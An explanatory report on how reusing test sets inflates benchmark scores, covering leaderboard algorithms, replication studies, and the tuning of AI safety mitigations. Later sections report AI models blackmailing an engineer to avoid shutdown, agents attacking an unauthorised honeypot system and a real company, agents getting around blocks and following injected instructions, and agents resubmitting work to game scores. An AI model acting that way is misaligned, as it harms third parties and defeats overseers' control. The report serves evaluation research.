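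This limits how much a developer can learn from the replies. With two-point steps, the published score can rise only about fifty times, however many models the developer submits. In the voting attack, the developer would learn nothing about most of the random sheets. Of 400 sheets, only about seven, counting the first, would be expected to set a new record, and fewer would do so by the required step.

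The Ladder guarantees an accurate estimate of the best model so far, with an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), without limiting the number of submissions. Like the reusable holdout, it assumes independently drawn items and, if each developer has a separate ladder, it also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of items needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

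Because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of test items, halving it takes eight times as many items, ignoring the logarithm, compared with four times for models chosen in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a randomised version of the algorithm that needs between five and six times as many.

This theorem, too, is of little use for a test of ordinary size. For 400 submissions on 1,000 items, Blum and Hardt's formula gives a margin of more than 30 points for any choice of step. The practical evidence is better. They ran their voting attack on 4,000 items, using a version of the Ladder that requires each improvement to exceed one standard error of the paired difference. An ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the attacker's result, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance among that many random sheets. When they replayed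 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

The drawback is that developers learn very little from an unsuccessful submission. If a new safety measure lowers the score from 74% to 50%, the evaluator still reports 74%. That is acceptable in a contest, where only the best entry counts, but developers who use a test for diagnosis need to see the lower scores.

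Blum and Hardt also suggest that the Ladder may explain why repeated use of a test sometimes causes little overfitting. Developers who respond only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

### Many ways to be best

That explanation assumes everyone agrees on what "best" means. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ask what happens when a benchmark scores models on several criteria and users can weight them as they like. A model that sets no record under one weighting may set one under another, which means many more submissions can reveal new information about the test set.

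They illustrate this with three models and two criteria. The scores are losses, so lower is better, and the models arrive in the order shown.

| Model | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Equal weights | Criterion 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 0.1. The third model sets no record on that measure, so a Ladder that used only equal weights would reveal nothing about it. For a user who cares only about the second criterion, the third model wins by 0.3. The second and third models therefore each beat every earlier model by at least 0.1 under some weighting.

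Allouah and Duchi call the maximum length of such a sequence the frontier capacity. With a single score between 0 and 1 and a required margin of 0.1, the sequence can contain at most 11 models. When users can combine several criteria in any proportion, this capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. With enough criteria, every submission can be the best for some combination of them, so every reply can reveal something about the hidden items.

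The researchers work out how large a test set must be, in the worst case, to estimate the best score reliably after k submissions. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows like log k, although the multiplier rises steeply as criteria are added. Once the number of criteria reaches a large enough multiple of log k, the required size grows like √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

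At that point, tracking the best model needs about as much data as answering k arbitrary questions that depend on earlier answers, so the Ladder loses its main advantage. The √k requirement remains even if the evaluator announces only which model is approximately best, without scores. It also remains if users choose all their weightings in advance.

Letting users rank models on only one criterion at a time helps. With eight criteria and a margin of 0.1, this allows at most 81 successive records. An evaluator would have to release only those records, though, because anyone with the full set of scores can calculate any weighted average.

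Allouah and Duchi also propose a Frontier Ladder, which adds a model's scores to the published record only if they clearly improve on earlier models under some permitted weighting of the criteria. It also adds noise to what it releases. When there are few criteria, it needs roughly the theoretical minimum amount of data. With many criteria, even this method can't avoid the √k factor.

### Attacks on four benchmarks

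To test whether the problem arises outside the theory, Allouah and Duchi attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. For each benchmark, they chose two models with different strengths and built thousands of routers, programs that send each prompt to one model or the other. The routers chose at random, before the attacker saw any results from the reused test items, so their average scores could vary by luck, but none had learned which model suited which prompt.

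The attacker submitted the same routers to two leaderboards. The scalar leaderboard published only a router's overall score, and only if it set a new record. The richer leaderboard published a router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker then combined promising routers by majority vote, as in Blum and Hardt's attack, and submitted the result. The attacker was allowed 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the others.

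The researchers repeated the attack 250 times for each benchmark, each time splitting the items differently into a reused set and a held-out set. The score gap in the table is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on the held-out items. Each figure is the 90th percentile across trials, so about nine in ten trials had a gap no larger than this. A false winner is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

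| Benchmark | Score gap, richer feedback | Score gap, scalar feedback | False winners, richer feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61.2% |
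| Average | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out items. On HELM Capabilities, which had 68 genuine models, the attacker's average rank with richer feedback was 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

The amount of information released helps explain the difference. On HELM Lite, the richer leaderboard revealed the scores of about 13,000 random routers in an average trial. The scalar leaderboard revealed only two router scores across all 250 trials, because the routers almost never beat the best genuine model.

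The high false-winner rates for scalar feedback came from a leaderboard that published every new record, however small, so they don't show a failure of the Ladder. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate for scalar feedback fell from 56.0% to 8.4%. The same margin reduced the rate for richer feedback only from 93.2% to 66.8%. Larger margins lowered it further but eventually hid real improvements too.

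These were deliberate attacks that used thousands of random submissions to extract information from the scores. Ordinary developers try far fewer versions and have reason to expect their changes to help. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development, and they acknowledge that studies of repeated test-set use in image recognition and Kaggle contests have been largely reassuring. Those studies mostly concerned tests with a single main score, so they are weaker evidence about tests with many scores.

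Safety reports look more like the richer case, because they score many categories of harm as well as over-refusal, and readers disagree about how much each score should count. One version of a model may be the best at refusing requests about weapons, another at handling conversations about self-harm, and a third at answering harmless questions. The developer can then copy or combine the strengths of each in the next version.

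A developer who tests models in-house also sees more than the attackers did, because the scores have no added noise and include those of versions that set no record. Testing 50 versions of a filter in ten categories gives the developer 500 scores to learn from, many of them based on few prompts. The Bonferroni correction can account for 500 comparisons planned in advance, but not for a fifty-first version assembled from whatever did best in each category.

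## How much has repeated use distorted results in practice?

Researchers have measured the distortion from ordinary reuse, as opposed to deliberate attacks, by rebuilding old test sets, comparing public and hidden scores in competitions, and deliberately tuning models on test data. Most of these studies concern image classifiers, and they found less distortion than the theory allows. The most worrying evidence comes from a chatbot leaderboard where some companies had many more attempts than others.

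### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers for almost ten years on CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

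For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them using the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals. Paid workers looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given class. Each grid also included some original ImageNet photographs. The researchers measured how often workers selected these, then chose 10,000 new photographs with a similar selection rate.

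Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the results:

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 → 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
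| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

With 10,000 images, chance would move a score by only about one point. The more plausible explanations for the drops are that years of tuning inflated the original scores or that the new images are harder. Telling these apart requires comparing the drops across many models. If tuning were the cause, later models should lose the most, because their developers had more earlier scores to learn from.

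The later, more accurate models actually lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues summarised the relationship with a straight line for each test:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that gained five points on the original CIFAR-10 set therefore gained about 8.5 on the new one.

The steep CIFAR-10 slope exaggerates the newer models' advantage, because their original scores were already close to 100%. The researchers suggest a simple model in which image difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a classifier has skill s:

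accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's Φ⁻¹(accuracy) should fall by the same amount. For the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's summary of results, it falls by 0.42 to 0.48, and by 0.45 for both the best and the worst. The new test was harder by about the same amount for all seven, with no sign that later models had gained more from tuning.

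To see how much the choice of images matters, the researchers made three ImageNet sets from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels:

| How they chose the photographs | Average share of workers who selected each one | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection rates | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a rate of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
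| The most often selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs alone changed average accuracy by about 14 points. A shift in the data could therefore plausibly have caused the original drop, but this result doesn't show what the shift was. Workers selected the original photographs at a rate of 0.71, almost the same as in the matched set, yet models did far worse on the matched set. Recht and colleagues call the shift their leading hypothesis. They also accept that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which their method couldn't detect.

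### Public and private scores in competitions

Competitions allow a cleaner comparison between reused and unused test items because the organisers can draw both from the same source. Kaggle uses one part of its test data to score a public leaderboard and a private part to decide the final ranking, as the Netflix Prize did. An entrant who has overfitted the public part should do worse on the private one.

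Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private results of more than one hundred Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study as showing that the public leaderboard predicted the private ranking remarkably well, even with thousands of teams in the same contest. Sculley and colleagues wrote as current or former Kaggle staff and have an interest in defending competitions, but they say the result surprised them.

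*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies several exceptions, competitions with large average gaps between public and private scores. In a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in physics data, the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score. The team's results show a sharp peak on the public data that is missing from the private data.

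A fall in rank doesn't always mean overfitting, though. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a search leaderboard whose top public entry would be expected to rank third or fourth on private queries, depending on the measure. But there were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, and with so few, even the best system would often fail to rank first.

### Why ordinary tuning does so little harm

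Besides the Ladder explanation, in which developers respond only to clear improvements, researchers have suggested that models are too similar for developers to exploit chance differences between them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity in 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent.

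Picking the best of many models inflates a score only if some were luckier than others, and models that fail on the same images mostly get lucky or unlucky together. For two equally accurate models tested on ImageNet's 50,000 images, the paired formula puts the standard error of the gap between their scores at √(0.38/50,000), or 0.28 points, if they disagree on 38% of the images, but only 0.17 points if they disagree on 15%. The random answer sheets in the voting attack disagreed on half the items, which gave the attacker much more chance variation to exploit.

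Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models of typical accuracy a tester could score on ImageNet and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The ordinary guarantee, which ignores similarity between models, allows 257,397 models. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many. If the models all classified the same easy images correctly and made independent mistakes on the rest, the limit would be about 100 million. That assumption isn't strictly true, because the models also share mistakes on hard images.

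These figures apply to models chosen before any scores come back. The researchers also studied an automated search that uses earlier results to choose new designs for CIFAR-10 models. Twenty randomly chosen designs from the search agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent. The twenty top-scoring designs were just as similar. Models can therefore remain similar when developers use feedback, although nobody had shown this outside image classification.

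### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this distortion directly. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly a model adjusts to its errors. Choosing them by test score breaks a textbook rule, but the researchers found that well-known projects do something close to it. For example, the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version that scored best on one set and reported its score on that same set.

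The experiment covered two image benchmarks and three language tasks, with eight model designs for each. One run worked as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into training, validation and test portions.
2. Train 30 models of the same design with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
3. Select the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Subtract the first model's test score from the second's.

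The researchers made 30 runs for each design, which meant training 36,000 models in all. Both selections came from the same 30 models, so the difference in step 4 measures only the advantage of choosing on the test data. It can't be negative, and it is zero when both methods select the same model.

| Benchmark | Average advantage, by design (points) | Variation between runs (standard deviation, points) | Runs with no advantage |
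|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | 48.3% |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | 12.9% |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | 25.8% |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | 20.0% |

The advantage was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark. But it was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 35 of them, including 20 of the 24 in the paper's main results, which leave out RTE and CoLA. When the researchers tested their chosen CIFAR-10 models on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, the advantage was indistinguishable from noise.

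The advantage from test tuning can still distort results even though it is smaller than the noise, because it can only raise a score and so doesn't average out over many runs as variation between runs does. However, tuning every design on the test data hardly affected the rankings. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, two neighbouring designs swapped places on each of the other two, and the top design never changed.

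The experiment also tested a mild form of tuning. The largest model had 142 million parameters, and every task was classification. Each search tried only 30 combinations, though trying 100 for one design gave similar results. More importantly, the search was random, so no choice depended on an earlier score. Developers who use each result to decide what to try next could gain more, and so could a field that reuses the same test for years.

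### Publishing the best of many attempts

On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry method to turn the votes into a rating for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. The prompts keep changing, so this isn't a fixed evaluation set. But every rating is still noisy, so a company that can test many versions and publish only one may pick a version that rated well partly by luck.

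Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the Arena had let some companies test multiple model versions in private. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before launching Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate image leaderboard. Google had ten private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

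If a company submits N equally good versions, and the noise in each rating is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ, the highest rating will on average exceed the true one by σ times a number that grows slowly with N. The Arena's margins of error for one model in the study were about ±21 points, so σ was about 11.

| Versions tested | Expected gain | Gain if σ is 11 points |
|---|---|---|
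| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 25 |

In practice, versions also differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the best observed rating beats the average by the same multiple of √(σ² + τ²), and a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead is real. If τ is also 11 points, the best of 27 versions would appear about 31 points better than average, and half of that lead would be real.

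Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. That difference is well within the margins of error, but a company could still have published the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated testing more versions, but the paper's figures for this are hard to reconcile. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

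Private testing also gives companies more of the users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained three versions of a small model with different proportions of it. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena, and GPT-4o compared its answers with a rival model's. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the version trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The latter scored slightly lower on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, with 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

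Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few votes.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it publishes a rating only for the model a company releases, and that any company may test several versions. LMArena also disputes the claim that testing several versions automatically gives an advantage, The Decoder reports. It says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new users vote. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

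New votes do correct for luck, though perhaps not as quickly as the reply suggests. If the site pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 from private testing removes only about half of the inflation, and cutting it to a tenth takes 18,000 new votes. By then, the press has already reported the launch-day ranking. New votes also don't remove the part of the lead that is real, which a company with one attempt had no chance to gain. The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first public answer did not address the central complaint, that companies could publish only their best result.

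### Shared reuse and unequal access

In both the ImageNet replication and the test-tuning experiment, scores changed for almost every model but the order mostly survived. Reuse did little harm to rankings when everyone had similar access to the test. A few results from Fregonara and colleagues show what could happen if only one competitor tuned on the test data. These are the average scores of the two leading designs on MRPC, the paraphrase task:

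| Design tuned on the test data | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.23% | 85.96% | DeBERTa by 0.27 points |
| Both | 87.22% | 87.13% | DeBERTa by 0.09 points |
| Only RoBERTa | 86.23% | 87.13% | RoBERTa by 0.90 points |

The first two gaps are too small to show which design is better. The third is more than three times the size of the first and favours the other design, even though only the selection method changed. Unequal private testing on the Arena causes the same problem, as does a leak that reaches only one model.

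A stable ranking is enough for choosing among clearly different models, but it offers little help in choosing between models with similar scores. On ImageNet, the model that had ranked fourth moved to first on the new images. A stable ranking also doesn't make the scores accurate, so it isn't enough for anyone who needs the score itself, for example to decide whether a failure rate is low enough for release.

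### From image classifiers to language models

Research on language tasks has found some similar evidence. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) retrained and tested 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 on six sets of questions written by people. Their developers had tested all 20 on the popular benchmark SQuAD. The methods ranked similarly across the six sets, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.94, so most of the improvements were not specific to SQuAD. The ranking on bAbI, a set of questions generated by a program, did not match the others.

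Those methods predate today's chatbots, and each had a known training set, which Sculley and colleagues argue is the crucial difference. An ImageNet researcher trained a new model on fixed data and tested it on separate images from the same source. Modern language models may have trained on the test itself, and every major one that Sculley and colleagues tried could describe the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. They would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone sends it to a model over the internet. Most testers could not meet that standard, but it addresses a risk that the image studies mostly avoided.

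The closest counterpart to the ImageNet replication for language models is GSM1k, on which some model families scored several points lower than on the original GSM8k, while the leading models lost little or nothing. Similarity between models may also protect language tests from overfitting, since models with similar overall accuracy tend to perform similarly on individual questions. But developers comparing versions of one model often look for differences of a point or two, which is about the advantage gained by tuning on the test set in the small language tasks.

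Small test sets are another reason for caution. The guarantee for 257,397 models relies on ImageNet's 50,000 images, but many safety tests have only a few hundred prompts. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, test tuning gave the largest advantage on RTE, which had only about 500 test items. The private set of ARC-AGI's visual puzzles had just 100 tasks. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Even if entrants had fixed all 10,000 submissions before seeing any scores, Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee that the scores were accurate only to within about 25 points.

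## Do mitigations tuned on a test set work outside it?

Studies of test reuse mostly measure whether a model that does well on one set of items will do as well on new items of the same kind. A safety measure also has to work on requests unlike any in the test, because users and attackers will send them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 for resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as an email. The model improved against attacks through email and got slightly worse against attacks through function calls, which connect it to other software. But OpenAI warns that both tests are splits of the data it used for training, so they don't show how well GPT-5.4 would resist new attacks.

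### How a mitigation can fit its test

A test set split off from the training data is still useful. If the developer kept the test items out of training, a low score shows that the training failed even on the kind of attack it covered. A high score is harder to interpret, because the same process produced both sets and the model may have learned patterns specific to that process. For example, if every attack in the data claims to come from the user's manager, a model can pass by treating every message that claims to be from a manager as an attack.

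Developers can create the same problem when they repair failures by hand. Someone who reads the failed items and writes training examples that closely resemble them may teach the model to recognise the items' wording. The score rises, but the model still misbehaves when a request is phrased differently. Choosing between training recipes by their test scores has a similar effect, because it favours recipes that score well by chance or suit this test set over recipes that work more widely.

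Suppose a developer compares a filter with a round of safety training, and in real use half of all attacks are of kinds missing from the test:

| Mitigation | Attacks like those in the test | New kinds of attack | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 98% blocked | 60% blocked | 79% blocked |
| Safety training | 92% blocked | 85% blocked | 88.5% blocked |

The test puts the filter six points ahead, although the safety training protects users better.

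### Training against the test

In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took drastic action to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tried the most direct fix. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in them, and measured how far the effect carried over. They also tried a quite different kind of training data, conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. The misalignment rate below is averaged over three tests, which cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

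| Training data | Amount (tokens, or word fragments) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with the model's ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples that showed only the right action helped surprisingly little, even though in every one a model resisted a temptation very similar to those in the test. The rate fell much further when the examples also explained why the action was right.

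Training directly on scenarios similar to these three tests did not reduce misalignment in a separate set of automated audits, although a developer who looked only at the tests might have thought the larger set of scenarios had solved the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorts to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

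The model trained on advice did best overall on the automated audits in an older version of Anthropic's assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, and training on scenarios unlike the test would have achieved little by itself. Anthropic had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%.

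Kutasov and colleagues think training against a test is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, where the test covers most of the problem. But the blackmail test was meant to sample a much broader failure, so fixing the sampled cases left most of that failure in place.

### From conversations to agents

The original blackmail behavior was itself a failure of safety training to transfer. Nearly all the safety training Anthropic gave Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models that mainly chatted, but in the blackmail scenarios the model was an agent that could send emails and take other actions by itself. A developer who tested only conversations would have seen that the training helped, but not that it failed to carry over to agents.

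Kutasov and colleagues now mostly blame the bad behaviour on the gap in safety training, rather than on some other part of the training encouraging it. Better safety data reduced the problem, and later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not bring it back. Just adding tool descriptions to the old safety-training conversations, whose requests didn't call for any tools, substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests.

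However, training on conversations can also improve behaviour in agent tasks. The advice data contained only conversations, yet it worked about as well on the agent tests as 28 times as much data modelled on those tests. In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to hold, then on simple question-and-answer pairs. This also improved their behaviour in complex agent tasks.

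In a toy version of that experiment, researchers trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both identical training on preferences about cheese. When asked about unrelated subjects such as art and transport, each model expressed preferences that followed the values in its own documents. A test on cheese alone would presumably have given both models the same score and missed this difference.

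### Tuning by automated researchers

AI agents can now tune mitigations against tests far faster than people can, so keeping tuning and test data separate matters more. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, prompt injection, social bias and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores.

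The researchers kept three kinds of test apart:

| Test | What the agents saw | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five tuning benchmarks for each fault | Names and scores, but no test items | Ranking every method |
| One held-out benchmark for each fault | Nothing | Choosing among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated audit using conversations of one to five turns | Nothing | Final test |

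For each tuning benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would get 43%, less than a method that closed half the gap on all three. A method that failed to improve on just one of the benchmarks got a combined score of zero. This makes it harder to get a high score by fitting a single benchmark.

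An agent can learn about hidden test items from scores alone, and these agents received a separate score for every tuning benchmark. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that the agents could not overfit a benchmark because they never saw its items. The held-out benchmark and the Petri audits are better safeguards. On the held-out benchmark, the method that ranked first in tuning beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose which leading method to study further, so they treat that benchmark as tuning data for that choice and use Petri as the test. In the Petri audits, the chosen methods made models safer for almost every fault and conversation length.

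The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents tuned against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The main experiment therefore succeeded partly because the agents had several tests that measured the same fault in different ways.

Similar tuning scores didn't guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere. In two extra runs, the researchers made agents look for more novel methods, and these did at least as well on the tuning benchmarks as the usual ones. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much better than the usual one at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy.

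For comparison, 28 human researchers who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. For the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

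Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. If all 150 methods had been equally good, luck alone would have put the highest score about 2.6 standard errors above the average. The comparison also used the benchmarks the agents had been tuning against. Comparing the winners on the held-out benchmark would have removed much of that advantage.

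The researchers also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs without one. Human guidance therefore didn't seem to help, at least on the same benchmarks.

A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one flagged attempt, one of these reruns, reached the top three for its fault, and no flagged attempt became a reported method. However, the monitor was based on the same model as the agents, so it might have overlooked the same things.

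In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Because Sonnet 5 was tuning against Petri itself, the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment, where nobody had chosen a method by its Petri score.

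*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Held-out benchmarks may not remove this danger. The warning concerns work that is hard to check, and Chen and colleagues chose faults with established benchmarks partly to avoid that difficulty, but someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks represent the fault well. If every benchmark for deception leaves out the same kind of lie, a method can pass all of them without making that kind of lie less common.

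### A test built after an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hard problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, were central to the incident. In response, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its assigned target when it can't solve the problem. *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, gives failure rates of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

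In ExploitGym, a model proves that it has solved a problem by capturing a hidden item called a flag. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. This system, called a honeypot, was easier to break into than the real target. A well-behaved model should leave it alone, even if its legitimate attempts keep failing. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cybersecurity safeguards and chose the cases to provoke cheating, so the result doesn't directly measure how often models cheat in normal use.

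OpenAI reports three failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol: 48.2% in the announcement, 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort in the system card, and 59.6% in a later appendix, which used a slightly updated version of the test. OpenAI doesn't explain why the announcement's figure is lower, but it may count only successful attacks on the honeypot. That would fit the appendix, where 53.0% of runs ended in success, because successes would then make up a similar share of attempts in both cases. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison with Astra, which made no attempt in any version reported at launch or in that appendix.

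OpenAI says it built no honeypot training environments to target this test or recreate the incident, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions when they arose in other training tasks. If that is accurate, Astra's score of zero is evidence that it applied what it had learned to an unfamiliar situation. If OpenAI had trained Astra on similar honeypots, the score would mainly show that the training worked on the kind of case it covered, as with the prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4. Outsiders can't check how closely the other training tasks resembled the test, and the test covers only two planted systems.

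The number of runs also limits how much a result of zero can show. In the updated test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the assigned problem in 0.3% of cases, which implies at least 286 runs. If Astra had at least as many runs, and they were independent, its true failure rate on such problems could still be as high as about 1%. The uncertainty would be greater if the runs repeated the same few problems.

Results on related tests are a better guide to how widely the improvement extends. OpenAI reports these failure rates for the two models:

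| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get around a second model that has blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built the second and third tests after Astra had finished training, but doesn't say this about the honeypot test. Astra's 19% on the third test is still a large improvement, but it shows that a model with a perfect honeypot score can violate other limits. The smaller GPT-6 Sol also avoided the honeypot every time but followed the message board's improper instructions in 11% of cases.

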